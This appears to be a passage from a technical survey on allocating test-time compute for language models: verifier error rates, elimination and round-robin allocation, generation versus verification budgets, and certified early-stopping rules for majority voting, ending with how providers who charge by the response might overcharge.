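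Under elimination, a query stays active after a false rejection, so the model can try again. If β is 20%, a query with a 10% pass rate takes 12.5 responses on average instead of 10. A false acceptance, however, removes the query for good with a wrong answer. This will eventually happen even to a query that the model can never solve. If α is 5%, the chance that it happens to such a query within 16 responses is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%.

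### The ceiling on verified success

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, pointed out that more sampling can make up for false rejections but not for false acceptances. Iyengar gives an exact formula. A single response is both correct and accepted with probability p(1 − β), and the verifier accepts it, rightly or wrongly, with probability

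a = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α.

If the system draws N responses and submits the first accepted one, or a random one of those accepted, its answer is correct with probability

[p(1 − β)/a] × [1 − (1 − a)^N].

The first factor is the verifier's precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct. The second is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one response, which approaches 1 as N grows. Precision does not depend on N, so it limits the success rate however high coverage rises. With α = 5% and β = 20%, the limit is 94% for a query with a pass rate of 50%, 64% at 10% and 25% at 2%.

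False rejections also lower the ceiling, because after rejecting a correct response the verifier may go on to accept a wrong one. Without false rejections, the ceiling for the query with a 10% pass rate would be 69%. They leave precision unchanged only if α is zero.

If a wrong answer is worse than no answer, stopping early can be better even when compute is free. Suppose a correct answer has a value of 1 and a wrong one has a value of −c. Another response is worth drawing only if p(1 − β) is greater than c(1 − p)α. With α = 5% and no false rejections, the pass rate must be above 4.8% for c = 1 and above 16.7% for c = 4. Repeated failures lower the estimated pass rate, so a query that starts above this threshold can fall below it. Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, using the original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests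 to judge whether answers were correct. The best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero for weak models when the penalty for errors was high.

The false acceptance rate also depends on the model that writes the responses. Across 17 models on HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce more false positives, but they measure the share of passing programs that are wrong. Both findings can be true because a strong model writes few wrong programs, even if a larger share of them pass.

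For reward models, the effect depends mostly on the threshold. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than those from the 8-billion-parameter version. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. An operator who changes the language model should therefore choose γ again.

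### When false acceptances cancel the value of a prior

Bae uses the same acceptance probability a to study allocation. Every accepted query leaves the pool, whether or not its answer is right. If the pass rates are known and a wrong answer is no worse than none, the best order is still from the highest p to the lowest, because the next response to a query adds a correct accepted answer with probability p(1 − β), which does not depend on α. If β differs between queries, the order follows p(1 − β). Verifier errors do change how much the order matters.

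Suppose 100 queries share a budget of 1,600 responses. Half of the queries have a pass rate of 2%, the other half are hopeless, and the verifier never rejects a correct response. The table compares round-robin with an operator who knows which queries are hopeless and leaves them until last.

| False acceptance rate | Solved by round-robin | Solved by informed operator | Wrong answers accepted, either way |
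|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 32.0 | 0 |
| 2% | 14.5 | 25.3 | 32 |
| 5% | 13.9 | 14.5 | 79 |

The informed operator loses more than half of the solved queries, because the verifier accepts wrong answers to solvable queries before the model gets them right. Round-robin loses almost none. False acceptances remove some of its solvable queries too, but they also remove hopeless ones, which frees responses for the rest. At 5%, nearly every query has left before the budget runs out, so the order in which they received responses hardly matters.

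A query takes 1/a responses on average to leave the pool. Once the average of 1/a over all queries is at most u, the average budget per query, no policy can do better than round-robin. In the example, this happens at a false acceptance rate of about 5.4%.

Bae expresses the threshold as the product u × α. It is 0.87 in the example, 0.88 for Pythia-1.4B on MATH and only 0.29 for Llama-3-8B on MATH, where far fewer problems are hopeless. A hopeless query stays in the pool for 1/α responses, so it takes more false acceptances to empty the pool of a batch with many such queries. Most of the possible gain disappears well before the threshold. For Pythia-1.4B, half of it is gone when u × α reaches about 0.25, at average budgets of 4, 16 and 64. This means a false acceptance rate of 6% at the smallest budget and 0.4% at the largest, so a verifier that is accurate enough for a small budget may be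 useless when the budget is increased.

Bae then added random verifier errors to the replays and gave the policies no information about them. The next table shows how many points Thompson sampling with a history prior gained over round-robin at an average budget of 16.

| Problems and model | No errors | 20% false rejections | 1% false acceptances | 2% false acceptances | 5% false acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
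| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | +11.1 | +12.1 | +10.1 | +6.7 | +0.6 |
| MATH, Pythia-6.9B | +11.7 | +11.6 | +8.8 | +7.3 | +0.3 |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | +3.4 | +4.7 | +3.4 | +1.9 | 0.0 |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-8B | +3.3 | +3.1 | +2.7 | +1.9 | +0.3 |

A false-rejection rate of 20% left the gain nearly intact. False rejections lower every query's chance of success by the same proportion, much like a slightly smaller budget. A false-acceptance rate of 2% removed about 40% of the gain, and a rate of 5% removed almost all of it.

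An operator might not notice the problem, because wrong acceptances look the same as correct ones. With a 5% false-acceptance rate on Pythia-1.4B, round-robin ended with accepted answers to 92% of the problems, but fewer than one in seven of those answers was correct. Mean pass rates in these four sets are only 1% to 9%, so wrong acceptances can easily outnumber correct ones.

### Tests with real reward models

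The simulated errors were random, so Bae also tested real ones, using stored reward-model scores for responses by Llama-3.1-8B. The problems came from MATH-500 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Bae kept only those with a pass rate below 30%. The history prior came from Llama-3.1-70B. Bae set each acceptance threshold so that about 1% or 5% of wrong responses would pass. The average budget was only two responses per problem, because round-robin with an exact verifier would already solve at least 90% of the problems with a budget of 16.

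| Problems | Verifier | Target false acceptance rate | Solved by round-robin | Gain from the prior (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, hard | Exact | 0 | 25.6% | +2.5 |
| MATH-500, hard | Qwen process reward model | 1% | 3.5% | +1.1 |
| MATH-500, hard | Qwen process reward model | 5% | 12.6% | +1.7 |
| MATH-500, hard | InternLM2 reward model | 5% | 2.1% | +0.9 |
| GPQA, hard | Exact | 0 | 23.3% | −2.7 |
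| GPQA, hard | Qwen process reward model | 5% | 0.8% | 0.0 |

With the Qwen model, which scores each step of a solution, roughly half of the gain from the prior remained on the hard MATH-500 problems. The estimate is imprecise, and the interval for the +1.7 just includes zero. The drop in the round-robin column is much larger than any gain from allocation. The Qwen model rejected 85% of correct responses when false acceptances were held to 1%. A false rejection rate of 20% adds few responses per query, but at 85% a query needs nearly seven times as many.

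The reward models barely distinguished correct responses from wrong ones on GPQA. A standard measure is the probability that a verifier scores a randomly chosen correct response higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for a verifier that guesses. On GPQA problems with pass rates below 20%, this probability was between 0.44 and 0.52 for the nine reward models that Bae screened. On comparable MATH-500 problems, it was 0.76 for the Qwen model and 0.60 for the next best.

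The GPQA results are weak evidence of how verifier errors affect the value of a prior, because the prior was poor. Its rank correlation with the true pass rates was only 0.22, and it lowered the score even with an exact verifier. The results do show that no allocation rule helps when the verifier cannot recognise a correct answer, since no policy solved more than about 1% of these problems with learned verifiers.

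A larger budget does not compensate for a weak verifier. With 16 responses per problem on the hard MATH-500 set and the 5% target, round-robin with the Qwen model solved 46% of the problems and accepted wrong answers to another 38%. With InternLM2, it solved 12% and accepted wrong answers to 53%.

### Why elimination can still beat uniform allocation

Zuo and Zhu used a different baseline from Bae's when they found that elimination beat uniform allocation at every budget, with both a weak and a strong reward model. They measured the gain from stopping on success, whereas Bae measured what a prior adds for an operator who already stops on success. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict.

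Stopping saves responses mainly on easy queries, where even a mediocre verifier is precise. With a pass rate of 90% and a false acceptance rate of 5%, more than 99% of accepted responses are correct. Uniform allocation chooses its final answer with the same reward model, so the verifier's mistakes affect it too. By Iyengar's formula, submitting the first accepted response is exactly as accurate as collecting more responses and picking an accepted one at random. After a response is accepted, extra responses help only if the scores can rank the accepted ones, and little ranking is possible when γ is set at the maximum score, as in most of Zuo and Zhu's experiments.

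The queries also differed. Zuo and Zhu used all of MATH-500, most of which Llama-3.1-8B answers correctly. For their own subset of very hard questions, they replaced the reward model with the answer key because the reward model's scores were less reliable there.

Zuo and Zhu also treat unaccepted queries differently from Bae. If no response to a query reaches γ, their algorithm still returns the best-scoring one, which may well be correct. Bae's tests count such a query as unsolved, so a strict threshold looks much more damaging there.

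Iyengar provides independent evidence that stopping at the first acceptance is worthwhile with imperfect tests. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, each problem's public tests served as the verifier, and the full test set determined whether a program was correct. Stopping at the first accepted program gave about the same success as using the whole budget, with 5% to 25% less compute. Using the saved compute on unsolved problems, and rechoosing the model after each failure, raised success by 0.56 points on average, with most of that gain coming from stopping. The gain is small because the models never solve most of these problems.

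### More responses or more checks

An operator can also spend part of the budget on better verification, or change how strict the verifier is, which takes no extra compute. The best strictness depends on the number of attempts. Iyengar examined a language model that judges patches for real software issues. With one attempt per issue, requiring a score of at least 0.5 lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because when the verifier rejected a correct patch, there was no other attempt to replace it. The paper's planning method used no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

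A system that may decline to answer can be stricter still. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) trained a reward model on comparisons that let annotators reject every response, so a score of zero marks the threshold of acceptability for any prompt. Ordinary best-of-N returned more than twice as many unacceptable responses with 32 candidates as with one. Their method samples in small batches, stops when it finds an acceptable response, and declines to answer if it finds none. This cut the failures by 70%. The test was on the sentiment of film reviews, so it is weak evidence about hard reasoning problems.

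Extra checks can use a lot of compute because a generative verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Generating N solutions and checking each one M times takes N(1 + M) long generations (*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, 2025). With 16 solutions and four checks each, that is 80 generations, enough compute to produce 80 unchecked solutions instead. Verifiers that output a score directly therefore suit small budgets better.

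*When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) recommends that systems with generative verifiers increase the number of solutions 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks per solution. With ten times the compute, the version that Iyengar adapted generates about 3.7 times as many solutions and runs about 2.5 times as many checks on each. But *NOVA* (2026) argues that no universal formula exists when only some candidates go to the verifier, because the best split depends on how well the system can rank candidates beforehand. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) accordingly has the system choose at each step whether to check an existing candidate or generate another.

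Iyengar's experiments with eight language-model judges support the view that no fixed split works everywhere. Each check went to a random judge and used as much budget as one response, and the majority decided. The table shows how far each rule fell below the best split in hindsight.

| Rule | MATH-500 (points lost) | GPQA (points lost) |
|---|---|---|
| One check per response | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine checks per response | 1.69 | 3.84 |
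| Adapted growth rule | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Split planned from a labelled pilot | 0.06 | 0.02 |

More checks raise the highest achievable success rate only if they lower the acceptance rate of wrong answers relative to that of correct ones. On GPQA, going from one check to nine cut the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct answers by 7%. With 64 responses per question, success rose by 4.8 points before counting the compute used on checks. On MATH-500, using nine checks slightly raised both acceptance rates, and success barely changed. A third of the wrong answers there were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote accepted them too.

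Elimination suggests rechecking only the responses that the verifier accepts. This would take less compute, because few responses to hard queries would need the second check. If that check were independent and also had a 5% false acceptance rate, the combined rate would be 0.25%, and the chance of wrongly accepting a hopeless query within 16 responses would fall from 56% to 4%. The judges' shared mistakes on MATH-500 suggest that the real improvement would be much smaller, unless the second verifier works differently from the first. Bae proposes testing a version that requires repeated acceptances only for queries that the prior marks as hopeless.

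## Stopping rules for majority votes when there is no verifier

Many queries have no verifier, so the operator's only evidence is how much the responses agree. Elimination can also use agreement, by dropping a query once a chosen share of its responses match. Deciding how much agreement is enough is a statistical problem about a single query, and it has its own theory.

### Identifying the most common answer

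Suppose each response from a model is an independent vote for one answer, and each answer has a fixed probability of being given, called its vote share. The mode is the answer with the largest vote share. The task is to find the mode with few responses while keeping the probability of returning any other answer below δ.

Finding the model's most frequent answer resembles best-arm identification, with answers as arms and vote shares as means, but the operator cannot choose which arm to pull. Each request returns whatever answer the model produces, so no algorithm can concentrate on the two leading answers as LUCB does. The most frequent answer so far is always the best guess, as Jain, Nair and colleagues (2021) point out in *PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences*, so only the stopping rule remains to be designed. Unlike in bandit problems, the operator may not know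 which answers are possible, and a strong rival to the current leader may not have appeared yet.

The change-of-measure argument from best-arm identification gives a lower bound here as well. The hardest alternative to rule out is one in which the two leading answers are tied at the average of their shares, p₁ and p₂. Each response supplies on average

p₁·ln(2p₁/(p₁ + p₂)) + p₂·ln(2p₂/(p₁ + p₂))

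of evidence against it. With shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, this is about 0.0072, so at δ = 0.05 any rule with a proven guarantee needs at least 2.65/0.0072 ≈ 370 responses on average. If the runner-up had only 10%, the minimum would be about 27.

### Adaptive-Consistency

Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023) proposed an early stopping rule, Adaptive-Consistency, in *Let's Sample Step by Step*. It uses only the vote counts of the leading answer and the runner-up, v₁ and v₂, to estimate the leader's share of their combined votes. With a uniform prior on that share, the posterior is Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1). Sampling stops when the posterior probability that the share exceeds one half is above 0.95. This probability is 0.94 at 5 votes to 1, so sampling continues, and 0.96 at 6 to 1, so it stops. Sampling also stops if the first four answers are identical.

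In tests on 17 reasoning and coding datasets, the rule cut the average number of responses by a factor of 3.3 compared with a fixed number of votes, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1%. GPT-3.5-Turbo used 10 responses per question instead of 40, while Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, used about 22.

The threshold of 0.95 does not limit the error probability to 5%, because the rule checks the votes after every response without correcting for the repeated checks. Suppose two answers have shares of 55% and 45%. The less common answer wins the first four votes in 4.1% of runs. In another 1.8%, it loses one of the first four votes but leads 6 to 1 after seven. The rule has therefore chosen the wrong answer in 5.9% of runs by the seventh response, when most runs have not finished.

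### PPR-1v1 and the price of a guarantee

Jain and colleagues' rule, PPR-1v1, has a proven error bound. It uses the same Beta distribution but looks at its density at one half, the value that corresponds to a tie. If the two leading answers have n votes between them and the leader has s, that density is

(n + 1)·C(n, s)/2ⁿ,

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. The rule stops when the density is at most δ/(K − 1), where K is the number of possible answers. The density was 1 before any votes, so with two answers and δ = 0.05, the votes must make a tie twenty times less plausible than it was at the start.

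If the answers were tied, the ratio of the initial density to the current one would be a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The ratio starts at 1, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This bound covers the whole sequence of responses, so the operator can check after each one without raising the error probability above 5%.

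The table gives the number of votes the leader needs before each rule stops.

| Votes for the runner-up | Adaptive-Consistency | PPR-1v1, two possible answers | PPR-1v1, four possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 11 | 13 |
| 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| 3 | 9 | 16 | 18 |

The guarantee roughly doubles the number of votes in these cases. As δ approaches 0, the expected number of responses under PPR-1v1 approaches the lower bound, but at δ = 0.05 it is still far above the bound. With shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, a typical run takes about 1,000 responses, compared with the minimum of 370.

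### A clear lead or a near-majority

PPR-1v1 requires the number of possible answers, which is known for multiple-choice questions but not for free-form ones. *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) avoids this requirement by grouping votes. Its Martingale Majority Certificate tests the leading answer against the runner-up and against all the remaining answers combined, and sampling stops when the leader has passed both tests. The combined group includes any answer that has not yet appeared, so a leader that outweighs the group also outweighs that answer.

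The second test comes close to requiring an absolute majority, though shares of 40%, 35% and 25% would pass. Suppose the leader has 40%, the runner-up 10%, and fifty other answers 1% each. The leader is four times as common as any rival, but the fifty minor answers together have 50%, more than the leader, so the certificate will almost never end sampling, however many responses the operator collects.

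Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, report that long tails of this kind are common in practice. In several of their experiments, the most common answer had 20% to 30% of the votes and thousands of others shared the rest. Their rule, CITE, certifies only that a given answer is the unique mode. It stops when two conditions hold:

- The evidence for the given answer over its strongest observed rival is at least 3/δ. With a votes for the answer and b for the rival, the evidence is (1 + λ)^a·(1 − λ)^b, averaged over several values of λ between 0 and 1.
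- A lower confidence bound on the answer's share is above an upper bound on the share of any answer not yet seen. After t responses, the upper bound is the smallest u for which (1 − u)^t/u is at most δ/3.

In the example with the long tail, 50 typical responses contain 20 votes for the leader and 5 for the runner-up. With λ = 0.6, the evidence is 124, and stopping at δ = 0.05 requires 60. No unseen answer can plausibly have a share above 12%, far below the leader's. CITE would therefore stop after about 50 responses if its values of λ suit the problem.

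Ignoring logarithms, the expected number of responses is at most of order 1/Δ² + 1/p, where p is the mode's share and Δ its lead over the runner-up, regardless of how many answers are possible. The second term accounts for the responses needed to rule out a rival that has not appeared.

In one simulation designed to resemble language-model answers, CITE certified the mode within 512 responses in 93% of runs, while the majority certificate did so in at most 0.2% of runs even with 2,048. On a set of olympiad-level science problems, where the model gpt-oss-20b gave about 250 different answers per problem, CITE certified the mode on about twice as many problems as the majority certificate with 1,024 responses each. The two rules performed similarly on emergency-room decisions, which have few plausible answers. On those decisions, CITE needed about 12 responses on average with Qwen3-30B.

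Ota and colleagues also identify a gap in the proof of the majority certificate. The leader can change during a run, with evidence carrying over to the new leader, and the proven bound does not cover this case. They show how to repair the proof, but the repair requires more samples. The gap may matter little in practice, since the certificate was wrong in at most 1.4% of their simulated runs, below the permitted 5%.

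CITE requires the operator to name the answer to be certified before seeing the votes. The operator can take the leading answer from a small pilot and certify it with fresh responses. It is an open question whether a version that certifies the current leader could keep the same bound.

### Refusing to answer

An operator with a spending limit may run out of money before any of these rules stops. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BARS*, therefore add a fixed maximum number of responses and a third possible result, a refusal. Their rule estimates the lead of the top answer over the second as the votes arrive. If a lower confidence bound on the lead passes a threshold, the rule stops after the next run of identical answers and returns the overall winner. If the lead is still unclear after a set number of responses, the rule checks whether the rest of the budget could settle the matter. With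 N responses left, K possible answers and a lower bound d on the lead, it continues only if

(K − 1)·exp(−Nd²/2)

is at most the permitted error probability, and otherwise it refuses. For four answers, a 5% limit and d = 0.5, N must be at least 33.

BARS has a certified mode with proven bounds and a practical mode with narrower intervals and no guarantee. Liu and colleagues used the practical mode in their language-model experiments because they had only 16 responses per question, too few for the certified mode to give any answers. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B needed 22.3% fewer responses than a fixed eight per question, but it declined 18.8% of the questions. On MATH, 82.5% of the answers it gave were correct, and it declined half of the difficult questions. Part of that accuracy comes from leaving out hard questions, so it is not comparable with accuracy on the full set. Declining a question is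 useful if the operator can pass it to a stronger model or a person.

### Votes compared with verified successes

Voting takes far more responses than checking with a verifier. Suppose the correct answer has a 40% share of responses and the runner-up has 30%. With an exact verifier, the first correct response arrives after 2.5 attempts on average, and six attempts include a correct one 95% of the time. Certifying the same answer by votes takes at least 370 responses. The number of votes needed scales with the inverse square of the gap between the two shares, while a verifier needs 1/p responses on average, where p is the correct answer's share, regardless of the runner-up's share.

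Much of the difference comes from the need for certainty. A fixed vote of about 190 responses would pick the right answer 95% of the time in this example, but the operator would need to know the shares to be sure that 190 was enough.

*Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) can reduce the number of responses needed by using the probabilities that the model assigns to all the options when it writes its final answer, instead of only the option it picks. If every response gave the same probabilities, the number needed would grow with 1/Δ instead of 1/Δ². For shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, it would fall from 139.5 to 10.5 per unit of ln(1/δ). The number doesn't fall if the model assigns all the probability to one option after the reasoning in each response. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, the method needed 46% to 96% fewer responses than rules that use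 only the answers.

The savings from using a model's answer probabilities along with its votes depend on how concentrated those probabilities are within each response. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured this for Qwen2.5-7B on 198 hard science questions. Even among responses that disagreed with the majority, the median response gave its chosen letter more than 700 million times the probability of the next most likely option. For such a model, the probabilities would add very little to the votes.

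Another approach is to make the votes more varied. In *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) alternate between solutions written in words and solutions written as programs, and stop when one of each kind gives the same answer. Worded solutions tend to contain arithmetic errors, while programs tend to formulate relationships badly, so the two seldom make the same mistake. Across five models and five sets of mainly mathematical questions, 78.6% of tasks needed only two responses. The method has no proven error bound. In the data used to set its parameters, more than 99% of agreements were "safe", but this includes cases where the agreed answer was wrong and a full vote of 40 responses would have been wrong too.

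### When the most common answer is wrong

All these guarantees concern the mode, and they hold equally whether the mode is correct or wrong. If each response has a 60% chance of giving a particular wrong answer and a 40% chance of giving the correct one, a majority vote is correct about 25% of the time with 11 responses and about 2% of the time with 101.

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports nine responses to each MATH-500 problem from both GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, the correct answer appeared at least once but lost the majority vote on 6.6% of problems.

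Voting makes a correct answer less likely on a much larger proportion of questions when they are hard for the model. Bahuguna drew 64 responses from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B to each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA. A majority vote of 64 responses was less likely to be correct than a single response on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Voting still raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

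These results are compatible because most of the losses are small. Voting lowers expected accuracy on a question by only five percentage points if the correct answer has a 5% share and loses, but can raise it by nearly 50 points if the correct answer leads with 50%. The share of questions harmed therefore makes voting's effect on the total score look worse than it is. The rates are also weak evidence about stronger models, because both models are small and near the limit of their ability here, where guessing among four options would score 25%.

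More important for stopping rules, agreement did not reveal which majorities were wrong. Among the questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's most common answer was correct only 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%. Bahuguna tested a rule that accepted the leading answer if it had at least 75% of the first eight votes and otherwise took a full vote of 64. The rule used 29% to 37% fewer responses than always taking the full vote, with almost identical accuracy. Bahuguna found no explanation for why agreement failed as a signal. The failure may be specific to very hard questions, because Cordero-Encinar and Duncan found that on MATH-500 the leading answer's margin was systematically smaller and more variable on harder problems.

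Some training methods that use no answer key reward a model for giving the most common answer among its own responses. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan prove that this shifts probability towards the model's most likely answer, so later votes need fewer responses. If that answer is wrong, this also makes the correct answer rarer.

The certificates also assume independent responses. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) warns that when the reasoning behind the responses is correlated, a rule may certify that an answer is favoured in the reasoning drawn for this prompt, but the operator wants to know whether the model favours it in general.

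### Providers who charge by the response

A stopping rule saves money only if whoever is sampling obeys it. Users often buy access to a model and pay for the computation that the provider reports. A provider who earns more from each additional response has a reason to keep sampling after the rule's stopping condition is met.

*Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that a dishonest provider can generate extra responses even if it commits to a published stopping rule and has to show the user the complete sequence of answers. The user can check the sequence against the rule, but the provider can present a record in which every response appears necessary. This works for both Adaptive-Consistency and PPR-1v1. The provider can add more responses when the two leading answers have similar shares, because long runs are then normal.

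Qiu and colleagues also considered an auditor who knows the model's answer probabilities and applies the most powerful statistical test available. In experiments with Llama, Qwen and distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, providers could still overcharge substantially under the best audit that falsely accuses at most 10% of honest providers. The number of extra responses varied widely and was very large for a few queries. A fixed price per query would remove the incentive to add extra responses, but it would give the provider a reason to stop too early.
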